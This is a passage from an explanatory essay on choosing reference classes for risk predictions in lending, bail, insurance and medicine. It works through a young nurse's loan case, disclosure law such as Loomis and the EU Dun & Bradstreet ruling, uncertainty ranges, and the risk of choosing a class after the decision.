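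Chang and colleagues treat model multiplicity and the reference class problem as equivalent and conclude that Reconcile can solve both. But Roth and Tolbert claim that Reconcile can resolve disagreements between models about many people, but can't solve the reference class problem for one individual.

The young nurse's case supports the more limited claim. One multicalibrated model puts her risk of default at 9.5% and another puts it at 5.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, Reconcile would leave both models unchanged. Even with a tolerance of one point, it would normally stop at once, because the models would differ by more than that for only 12 borrowers in 10,000. The lender would still have to choose between the models to decide whether she gets the loan.

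## How an AI should choose the class

When the data don't narrow the choice to one class, the AI has to choose based on what the decision is for. A doctor and a bank can reasonably put the same person in different classes.

### What differs between the cases

| | Statin | Bail | Loan | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears an error | The patient, whichever way it goes | A defendant jailed needlessly, or a victim | An applicant refused needlessly, or the lender | A driver who overpays while others underpay |
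| What has to be right | The advice for this patient | The decision about this defendant | The lender's total, and the decision about this applicant | The insurer's total |
| Better evidence to buy | A calcium scan | Little before a first hearing | Income, debts, a small first loan | Monitoring of the driver |
| Traits the person can change | Smoking, blood pressure | Almost none, since the record is past | Debts, future repayments | Mileage, braking and, at some cost, address |

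A woman lives in a city district where car thefts, loan defaults and arrests are all common. Her car insurer has a good reason to use her address, because local thieves and traffic endanger her car however carefully she drives. A lender has a weaker reason, since it can easily ask about her income and debts, which bear more directly on whether she can repay. A judge needs to know how often people with her risk score miss court in that county. But if the judge also counted her district's arrest rate, the heavy policing there would count against her.

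Her sex should count differently again. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men, which is easy to defend because a more accurate estimate helps the patient without harming other patients. When a car insurer uses sex, men's higher premiums cover most of what women save, so greater accuracy doesn't settle whether the insurer should use it.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) suggests also considering how much choice the person has between decision makers, how severe the consequences are, and whether the decision gives an opportunity or imposes a burden. A driver can get quotes from several insurers, but a defendant can't choose a judge, and jail is a severe burden. A court should therefore need stronger evidence for its choice of class than an insurer does.

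### A procedure

The procedure proposed below combines methods and warnings from the literature. An AI agent with access to an institution's records could carry out most of it.

1. Fix the outcome, the population and the period before looking at any rates. Otherwise, a developer can try different definitions until one gives the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that licenses drivers by their predicted risk of an accident but, because accidents are rare, trains its model on speeding violations. An objection is that some faults in a definition only become visible in the data, such as a change in how the police record arrests. The developer should then change the definition, record the change and start again.

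2. List the plausible classes, with a reason for thinking each one relevant, and let the person add to the list. This brings into the open a choice that a model would otherwise make unseen. But the list has no natural end, and a long one will probably include traits that fit by chance. Asking for reasons in advance reduces this risk without removing it, so the developer should also record how many classes were tried.

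3. Drop classes with too little data or an unsuitable population. The class of 12 young nurses would go at this step. As an example of an unsuitable population, Wang and colleagues note that courts across the United States use a risk tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. The drawback is that this step removes the classes that best describe people with rare traits. A dropped class should still count as a warning that the others may fit the person badly.

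4. Compare the remaining classes on data that nobody used to build them, especially on the people about whom they disagree. A class that fitted the old records by luck will usually do worse on new ones. However, new records from the same institution can repeat an old distortion. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital, when the real reason was that doctors had sent them to intensive care. Fresh records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the mistake, so the developer also needs to know how the institution treated the people in the data.

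5. Check whether the decision changes across the surviving classes. If they all put an applicant below the threshold, the lender can approve her without deciding which is right. This adapts a test from Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, which allows someone to rely on a merely probable claim if being certain of it wouldn't change the best action. The weakness of this step is that the classes may agree only because they all leave out the same important fact. An insurer also has to decide how large a difference matters, since almost any change of class alters the price.

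6. If the decision does change, seek more evidence about the person. Good evidence can make the choice of class irrelevant, as it did for the two loan applicants with clean repayment histories. But it costs time and privacy, and these costs fall on people whose classes happen to conflict.

7. If the conflict remains, refer the case to a human or choose the error that does less harm. A human can ask about facts that the records have no field for. A reviewer who sees only the same records, though, will just choose a class less consistently than the software would. Comparing harms also requires value judgements on which people will disagree.

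Suppose four estimates of the young nurse's default risk remain when her application reaches the sixth step: 2% from the class of nurses, 12% from under-25s, and 5.5% and 9.5% from the two multicalibrated models. The lender's threshold is 8%, so it would approve her on the 2% and 5.5% estimates and reject her on the other two. The lender can pay for a three-year repayment history, which is again clean for 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The last column gives the average gain in profit from checking this history, assuming as before that the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $1,150 on a default.

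| Estimate before the check | If the history is clean | If it isn't | Value of the check to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 5.2% | $0 |
| 5.5% | 1.6% | 13.4% | $22.25 |
| 9.5% | 2.9% | 21.9% | $41.50 |
| 12% | 3.8% | 26.7% | $34.00 |

If her history is clean, the lender should approve her whichever estimate it started with. If it isn't, the estimates still conflict, with three leading to refusal and one to approval. On three of the four estimates, the lender should be willing to pay at least $22 to find out whether her history is clean. These figures assume that a clean history is equally informative in every class.

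The lender then has to compare harms, and its 8% threshold reflects only its own gains and losses. Suppose refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs her $50. Including that cost raises the break-even risk to 11.5%, so the lender would approve an applicant whose estimated risk of default is 9.5%. But a default can hurt the borrower too. If it costs her $300, including both costs puts the break-even risk at 9.4%, and the lender would refuse her.

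### The Cosmos Club and the claim to be treated as an individual

These steps would allow a class defined by race if it predicted well. Philosophers often use an incident from 1995 to test moral limits on such classes. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was about to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The club had very few Black members, and nearly all its attendants were Black.

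Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that the woman chose a bad reference class. Franklin was 80, was entertaining guests and wasn't wearing the uniform that every attendant wore. Suppose the club had 48 Black attendants, all in uniform, and two Black members. Then 96% of the Black men at the club would be attendants, but none of those without a uniform would be. Gardiner adds that people tend to focus on race and gender even when other traits are more informative. On this account, ordinary standards of evidence are enough to show that the inference was bad, and a system that compared several classes could have avoided it.

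Bolinger holds that the assumption would have been wrong even if the woman's evidence had made it very probable. One such mistake does its victim little harm, but Black people face the same assumption from many strangers, and the repeated mistakes limit their chances to show authority and to advance. Waiting for a uniformed attendant would have inconvenienced the woman only slightly, so even a small chance of error was too high.

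In Bolinger's contrasting case, Franklin wears a staff uniform to a Halloween party as a joke. A guest who hands him a coat check is just as mistaken but doesn't wrong him, because a uniform has a public meaning and Franklin could easily have worn something else. By this standard, a lender has a stronger justification for using missed payments than for using first language, even if both predict default equally well. That justification is weaker for borrowers who missed payments because they fell ill.

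Gardiner objects to requiring stronger evidence for a belief when it is morally significant. A teacher who believed that half the class would do better than average, but refused to form any view of the other half, would be irrational, though perhaps kind. A model could make a similar error if it required more evidence to raise the estimated risk of people in a disadvantaged group than to lower it. Its estimates for that group would then tend to be too low. It seems better to leave the estimate alone and require more evidence before acting on it. Bolinger's argument allows this, because it mainly concerns what people may take for granted when they act.

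Many people would say the woman's mistake was failing to treat Franklin as an individual. The usual reply is that every prediction generalises from other cases. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) gives the example of a lost child in a supermarket who looks for someone in uniform. The child judges a stranger by group membership and wrongs nobody. The paper also quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who sees nothing inherently wrong with responding to people based on statistics.

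Two definitions of treating someone as an individual hold up against this reply. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Beeghly quotes, we do this if we use "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to us. Svea failed this test when it refused the Finnish applicant without asking about his income. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, requires decision makers to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person's choices have shaped their life. They may use group statistics, even about race, as long as they still give that evidence reasonable weight. An employer would violate this duty by rejecting an applicant over an old conviction despite obvious signs of rehabilitation.

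The definitions have different consequences for traits that nobody chooses. If we had a duty to treat everyone as an individual in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, a lender would have to consider an applicant's sex whenever it improved the estimate, although the law forbids this. The lender could usually satisfy Eidelson's duty without doing so.

Both definitions also depend on what information is available. Beeghly objects that a bigot who had grown up hearing only prejudice could satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. A lender could collect only postcodes and then claim to have used everything it had. To prevent this, the duty has to cover evidence that the lender could easily have asked for. Even then, that duty doesn't explain the ruling in *Manhart*, since nobody could have found out how long a particular woman would live. Limits on the use of sex and race therefore need further support,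 such as Bolinger's argument about repeated disadvantage.

### One rule at every lender

A class can also do more harm when many institutions use it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes two kinds of arbitrariness that the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguish. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision maker is inconsistent, or because the rule has no good reason behind it, as when a coach consistently picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software largely prevents inconsistency but can spread rules that have no good reason behind them.

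In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. It becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and so exclude the same person from a wide range of opportunities.

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, only one such person in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they all use the same score, one in ten is refused by all five. The lenders are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, an applicant refused by one lender cannot borrow from the others. Methods such as Reconcile, which bring models into closer agreement, could therefore leave more people refused by every lender if lenders used them on one another's models.

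One remedy is to add some randomness. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce goods such as college places and research grants, with a random draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In 2024, Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson made a similar case for randomness when institutions use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. A lender could approve a random share of the applicants whose surviving estimates fall on both sides of its threshold. It would also learn whether people it might have refused repay their loans. Alternatively, different lenders could deliberately use different classes.

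Variation also makes it easier for people who won't repay to get loans. If each of the five lenders wrongly approves 20% of future defaulters and their errors are independent, 67% of these people can get a loan somewhere, compared with 20% under a shared score. Some of them will be worse off for borrowing. Lenders that buy the same credit files may make similar mistakes even with different models, so using several models could achieve little.

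Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more. If two defendants had identical records, it would be hard to justify jailing one and releasing the other because of a random draw. Randomness is easier to defend in lending, where a refusal is less severe than jail, as long as the lender uses it only for applicants close to the threshold.

### Whether to predict at all

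Wang and colleagues take the stronger position that many predictions of this kind shouldn't drive decisions at all. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, a lending model and a life insurance model. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until their developers justify them.

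Their seven objections include several problems from the earlier cases, such as badly chosen outcomes and data from the wrong population. Two others would remain even if a developer found a good reference class. First, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't help. Second, a proper appeals process takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

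They also criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to use predicted deaths to decide who gets a hip or knee replacement. Giving other patients the operations planned for the 10% at highest predicted risk of death would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die. It would also postpone operations for 38,533 people who would have survived, nearly four for each operation avoided. This is a serious drawback, although other patients would benefit from the operations.

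The evidence is uneven across the eight systems. For the life insurance model, Wang and colleagues rate the support for all seven objections as partial or circumstantial, meaning it comes from similar products or from their own analysis. They attribute such gaps in direct evidence partly to companies' secrecy. The gaps are a good reason to make developers disclose more, but they don't establish that the model fails.

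The alternatives also use reference classes. Wang and colleagues praise the early distribution of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, which prioritized broad categories such as older people and health workers. Age was one such reference class, chosen because it strongly predicted death. Everyone could understand and debate the categories, and officials could include health workers partly to reward them for the risks they had taken. But people of the same age with very different risks often had to wait equally long.

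To answer the objections, a developer would have to show that decisions made with the model have better results than those made with a simple public rule or by people alone. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the PSA report in randomly selected cases. They reported in 2023 that seeing the report had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, which a validation study that only compared scores with outcomes could not have shown.

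Statins come closest to meeting the standard. Trials show that the treatment works, patients can refuse it, and a scan can help settle doubtful cases, though a calculator should still have to outperform a simpler rule based on age. Lenders can test their refusals by making trial loans to some applicants they would otherwise reject. Detention before trial is the hardest use to justify, because the defendant can't go to another court and nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. Courts can also remind defendants of their hearings, which is cheaper than detention and doesn't require a prediction. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminders make defendants more likely to appear.

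## Disclosing the class and defending it when challenged

People can dispute a reference class only if they know what it is. A useful disclosure includes the outcome and the period, the comparison group, the number of people in it, and the share who had the outcome. It also includes the rates in other plausible classes and whether any of them would have changed the decision. Without those rates, the person could not tell that the lender or court had a choice of classes.

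The young nurse's lender could send her this notice, in which the dates and the definition of default are invented.

> We have refused your loan because we estimate a 12% risk that you would default, meaning that a payment would be more than 90 days late within two years of taking out the loan. Our limit is 8%. We based the estimate on your age. Between 2019 and 2023 we lent to 1,000 people under 25, and 120 of them defaulted. We do not know whether you would. We would have approved you if we had used the default rate among all 10,000 of our borrowers (5%) or among the 400 who were nurses (2%). We have lent to fewer than 20 nurses under 25, which is too few for a reliable rate. We used age because it predicts default better than occupation among our borrowers as a whole, though this tells us little about young nurses. You can ask us to reconsider. If you show us a clean three-year repayment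 history, our estimate will fall to about 4% and we will approve the loan. You can also correct your details, or name another group and explain why we should compare you with it.

A list of main reasons would contain only "age". If the lender instead told her what she could change, it would advise her to apply again when she turns 25, because only 4.2% of its older borrowers defaulted. That advice is accurate and more useful than the list. But neither explanation includes the comparison group or the fact that nurses rarely default, so she wouldn't know that she had an argument to make.

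### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the main factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. Neither law requires the lender to disclose the default rate among people with that score.

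The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. Lenders can't excuse vague reasons by saying their model is complex, and they can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. A lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history". The circulars interpret the Act and the regulation, so the duty to give specific reasons would remain even if the circulars were withdrawn.

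The reasons themselves can depend on a hidden comparison group. The commentary accepts two ways of finding the main reasons from a scorecard. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant has these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
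|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 18 | 30 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls furthest short on age, by 10 points, but compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on time in her job, by 15 points. A lender that gave only the top reason could truthfully cite either for the same refusal.

### Loomis and the warning about groups

Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in July 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, that judges who see a COMPAS score at sentencing must also see a written warning about it. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited this among the reasons for refusing probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five under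 supervision.

Loomis objected that he couldn't check COMPAS's secret formula and that the court had judged him on group data. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it compared men with other men.

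Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. The warning has to cover five points:

- The developer keeps the weights secret.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
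- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study testing it on a Wisconsin population.
- Its developer designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The point about the national sample is the most useful, because it identifies a specific weakness that the state could fix. The point about group data applies to every statistical tool, so it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give COMPAS. The warning also omits the reoffending rate among people with the defendant's score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and rank people against a comparison group, so a judge can't read a probability from them.

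Bradley reasoned that Loomis could still challenge his scores, because he could check the 21 answers about his record and point to other facts. This let him correct errors about himself but not dispute the comparison. The trial judge later said that the score had only corroborated his own view and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The corroboration was weak because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered.

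### What European law adds

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and gave her a score that showed very good credit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation under the GDPR. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

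The judgment also prevents companies from refusing an explanation simply by claiming trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

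The Court did not discuss comparison groups. The nurse could argue that the group is part of the procedure, because the lender derived her 12% from it. The lender could reply that it only has to tell her she would have been approved at 25. The judgment's wording gives some support to both arguments.

According to Richard de la Tour (2024), an expert in the Austrian proceedings in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* wanted the company to disclose at least 25 comparable profiles, with names, so that CK could check what it had told her. The profiles would help show whether the company had scored similar people in the same way, but not whether people with her score fail to pay. Even if the company added that 3 of the 25 had defaulted, the 95% interval for the default rate would run from about 4% to 30%. To check the rate, a court would need the counts for the whole class, which a company can supply without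 names.

The SCHUFA judgment extended the GDPR's rules to a bureau whose score largely determines a lender's decision, but those rules still cover only decisions that count as fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation covers credit scoring, life and health insurance, and some assessments of the risk of reoffending, but not car insurance. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

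The amended Act doesn't make clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. In the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the amendment delayed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today could argue that the right already applies. A lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's reading seems somewhat stronger because the right depends on that classification.

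### Whether to show a range

None of these laws expressly requires a lender or court to disclose how uncertain an estimate is. In medicine, Riley, Collins and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) that every prediction model should provide this information. They built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from the records of 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The model built from 500 records gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% wouldn't know that the estimate was too uncertain to be of much use for this patient.

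The usual measures of accuracy can hide how much one person's risk estimate varies when a model is rebuilt. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) compares a model built on a small data set with one built on the full data. The small-data model scored slightly better at ranking patients, 0.82 against 0.80. The researchers then drew repeated samples from each data set and rebuilt the models. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, the rebuilt small-data models gave estimates from about 0% to 80%, while the rebuilt full-data models gave estimates from 15% to 25%.

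Taking uncertainty into account can change the decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The standard calculation gives 5.1%, so he would choose the biopsy. But the average of all the risks compatible with the data is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. They suggest getting more information before deciding if much of the range of compatible risks lies on each side of the threshold.

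A range of this kind covers only the uncertainty from limited data, not the uncertainty from the choice of class. The nurse's range is 10% to 14% when she is classed as a person under 25 and 0.9% to 3.9% when she is classed as a nurse. Either range alone would make her risk look well established, so a lender that wants to be honest about its uncertainty has to show her both classes.

Riley, Collins and colleagues don't recommend showing ranges to every patient by default. Some patients already struggle to interpret a single probability, and a range may make them anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor. Members of patient groups they consulted generally wanted the information. One called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty, but accepted that some would prefer not to know. These views come from people who volunteered to advise researchers, and they don't show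 whether ranges lead to better decisions.

A review by Politi and colleagues, cited by Riley, Collins and colleagues, concluded that patients' and doctors' reactions to uncertainty may depend on their characteristics and values, and on how it is presented. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution in communicating uncertainty, because researchers have not yet established the best way to do it. A range may be worth some extra worry for someone deciding whether to challenge a refusal, because it can give them grounds to do so.

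Doctors often explain a 30% risk by describing 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, but the data may contain no such people. A more accurate explanation describes 100 people to whom the model gives the same estimate, as Riley, Collins and colleagues also suggest.

### Gaming, privacy and overload

Lenders worry that applicants will exploit what they learn from disclosure. If the nurse's lender let applicants choose their class and publicised the low default rate among nurses, other people under 25 might claim to be nurses. With 600 false claimants who default at 12%, the class would have 80 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, and this 8% rate would be too high to justify approving anyone in the class. The lender can easily prevent this by asking for a payslip. Secrecy is easier to defend for facts that applicants can fake and nobody can check. It makes little sense for age,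 or for debt repayment, which the lender should want to encourage.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some numbers. Suppose one notice reports 12 young nurses with one default, and the next month's reports 13 with two. Anyone who knows which young nurse's two-year period ended in between can infer that she defaulted. The model notice therefore reports "fewer than 20" and gives no rate. The lender must also not publish figures for nurses aged 25 and over, because subtracting them from the total for all nurses would reveal the withheld counts. It could still show the exact numbers to a regulator or court, as the European judgment allows.

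The notice is also longer than a list of reasons, and many people won't read it all. A lender could start with the decision, the class and how to challenge it, then link to the other comparisons. It shouldn't make applicants ask for these comparisons, because those who most need them may not know they exist.

### Answering "I am not like them"

Most borrowers under 25 would be right to object that they aren't like the ones who default, since 88% repay. The lender can't reject the objection as false, but it can't accept it as proof either, because people who go on to default will make it too. The borrower needs evidence that is more common among repayers than among defaulters.

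By Bayes' theorem, lowering the nurse's estimated risk of default from 12% to 8% takes evidence about 1.6 times as common among repayers as among defaulters. A sincere letter promising to repay would hardly help. If 97% of repayers and 95% of defaulters would write one, her estimated risk would fall only to 11.8%. A clean repayment history is 3.5 times as common among repayers, so it is more than enough.

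The person should supply facts about themselves, and the institution should supply data about everyone else, since only it has that data. The table shows how this could work for four common challenges.

| Challenge | The person supplies | The institution supplies | It should concede if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My details are wrong" | The correct details | The record it used | The correction changes the decision |
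| "You left something out" | Proof of the fact | Evidence of how much such facts matter | The new estimate crosses the threshold |
| "Another group fits me better" | The group, and a reason for choosing it | Counts for both groups and their overlap | The decision would change and its own class isn't demonstrably better for people in the overlap |
| "Those people are from another place or time" | Nothing more | A test on recent local cases | It has no such test |

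By the last of these standards, Wisconsin should have conceded that it didn't know what Loomis's score meant in Wisconsin. Instead, the court allowed the score with a warning, which put the burden on the defendant even though only the state could have carried out the missing study.

The nurse's case falls under the third challenge. Cheng's comparison of the two classes favours age, but almost entirely because of borrowers who aren't young nurses. Only 12 people are in both classes, so the lender can't show that age predicts her risk better, and it should concede that its data don't establish a risk above 8%. It could still offer her a smaller loan, or refuse and admit that it is refusing because it is unsure. A court has no such excuse for detaining someone, because the state has to justify taking away a person's liberty.

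An institution shouldn't concede to everyone who complains. If the nurse asked to join the class of "nurses who repaid, plus this applicant", the lender could refuse because it can't know who belongs in it until the loan is over. If she pointed out that she was left-handed, the lender could show that left-handed people default as often as others. It should then give her the counts so that she can see that the claim was tested and failed.

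Someone other than the system must be able to change the result. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, where the tool misses important circumstances. An appeals process that never reverses a decision is probably not working, but a 10% reversal rate doesn't prove that staff are reversing the right decisions. A lender should track how many of the people it approves on appeal later default. Four defaults among the first 100 would be encouraging, but the 95% interval, about 2% to 10%, would include the 8% threshold.

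### Classes chosen after the decision

A lender could refuse the nurse for no good reason and then search its records for a class that justifies the refusal, such as borrowers under 25. If it had approved her, it could have defended that decision just as easily by pointing to nurses. Because the lender could have defended either decision this way, the defence is no evidence that it decided correctly.

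Such a search is even easier because some classes can have high default rates by chance. The lender could present one of these, and the figure would be genuine. A lawyer could likewise try ten traits on the heroin couriers and present only the one that fitted.

To rule this out, the lender has to record the class, the data, the model version and the threshold before it decides. If the applicant objects, the lender should rerun the same calculation. A language model's later explanation of the refusal is no substitute, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected the estimate. The European requirement to explain what a company "actually applied" supports the same approach. This mattered in CK's case because the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave her would not have explained the refusal.

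Applicants can also search for a convenient class. If the nurse could request unlimited comparisons, she would eventually find a group whose default rate was low by chance. She and the lender should therefore both name their groups and reasons before seeing the counts. Later evidence can still justify reversing a refusal or treating the next applicant differently. If the lender discovers next year that young nurses do default at 12%, it can use that rate from then on, but it can't claim that it knew this when it refused her.
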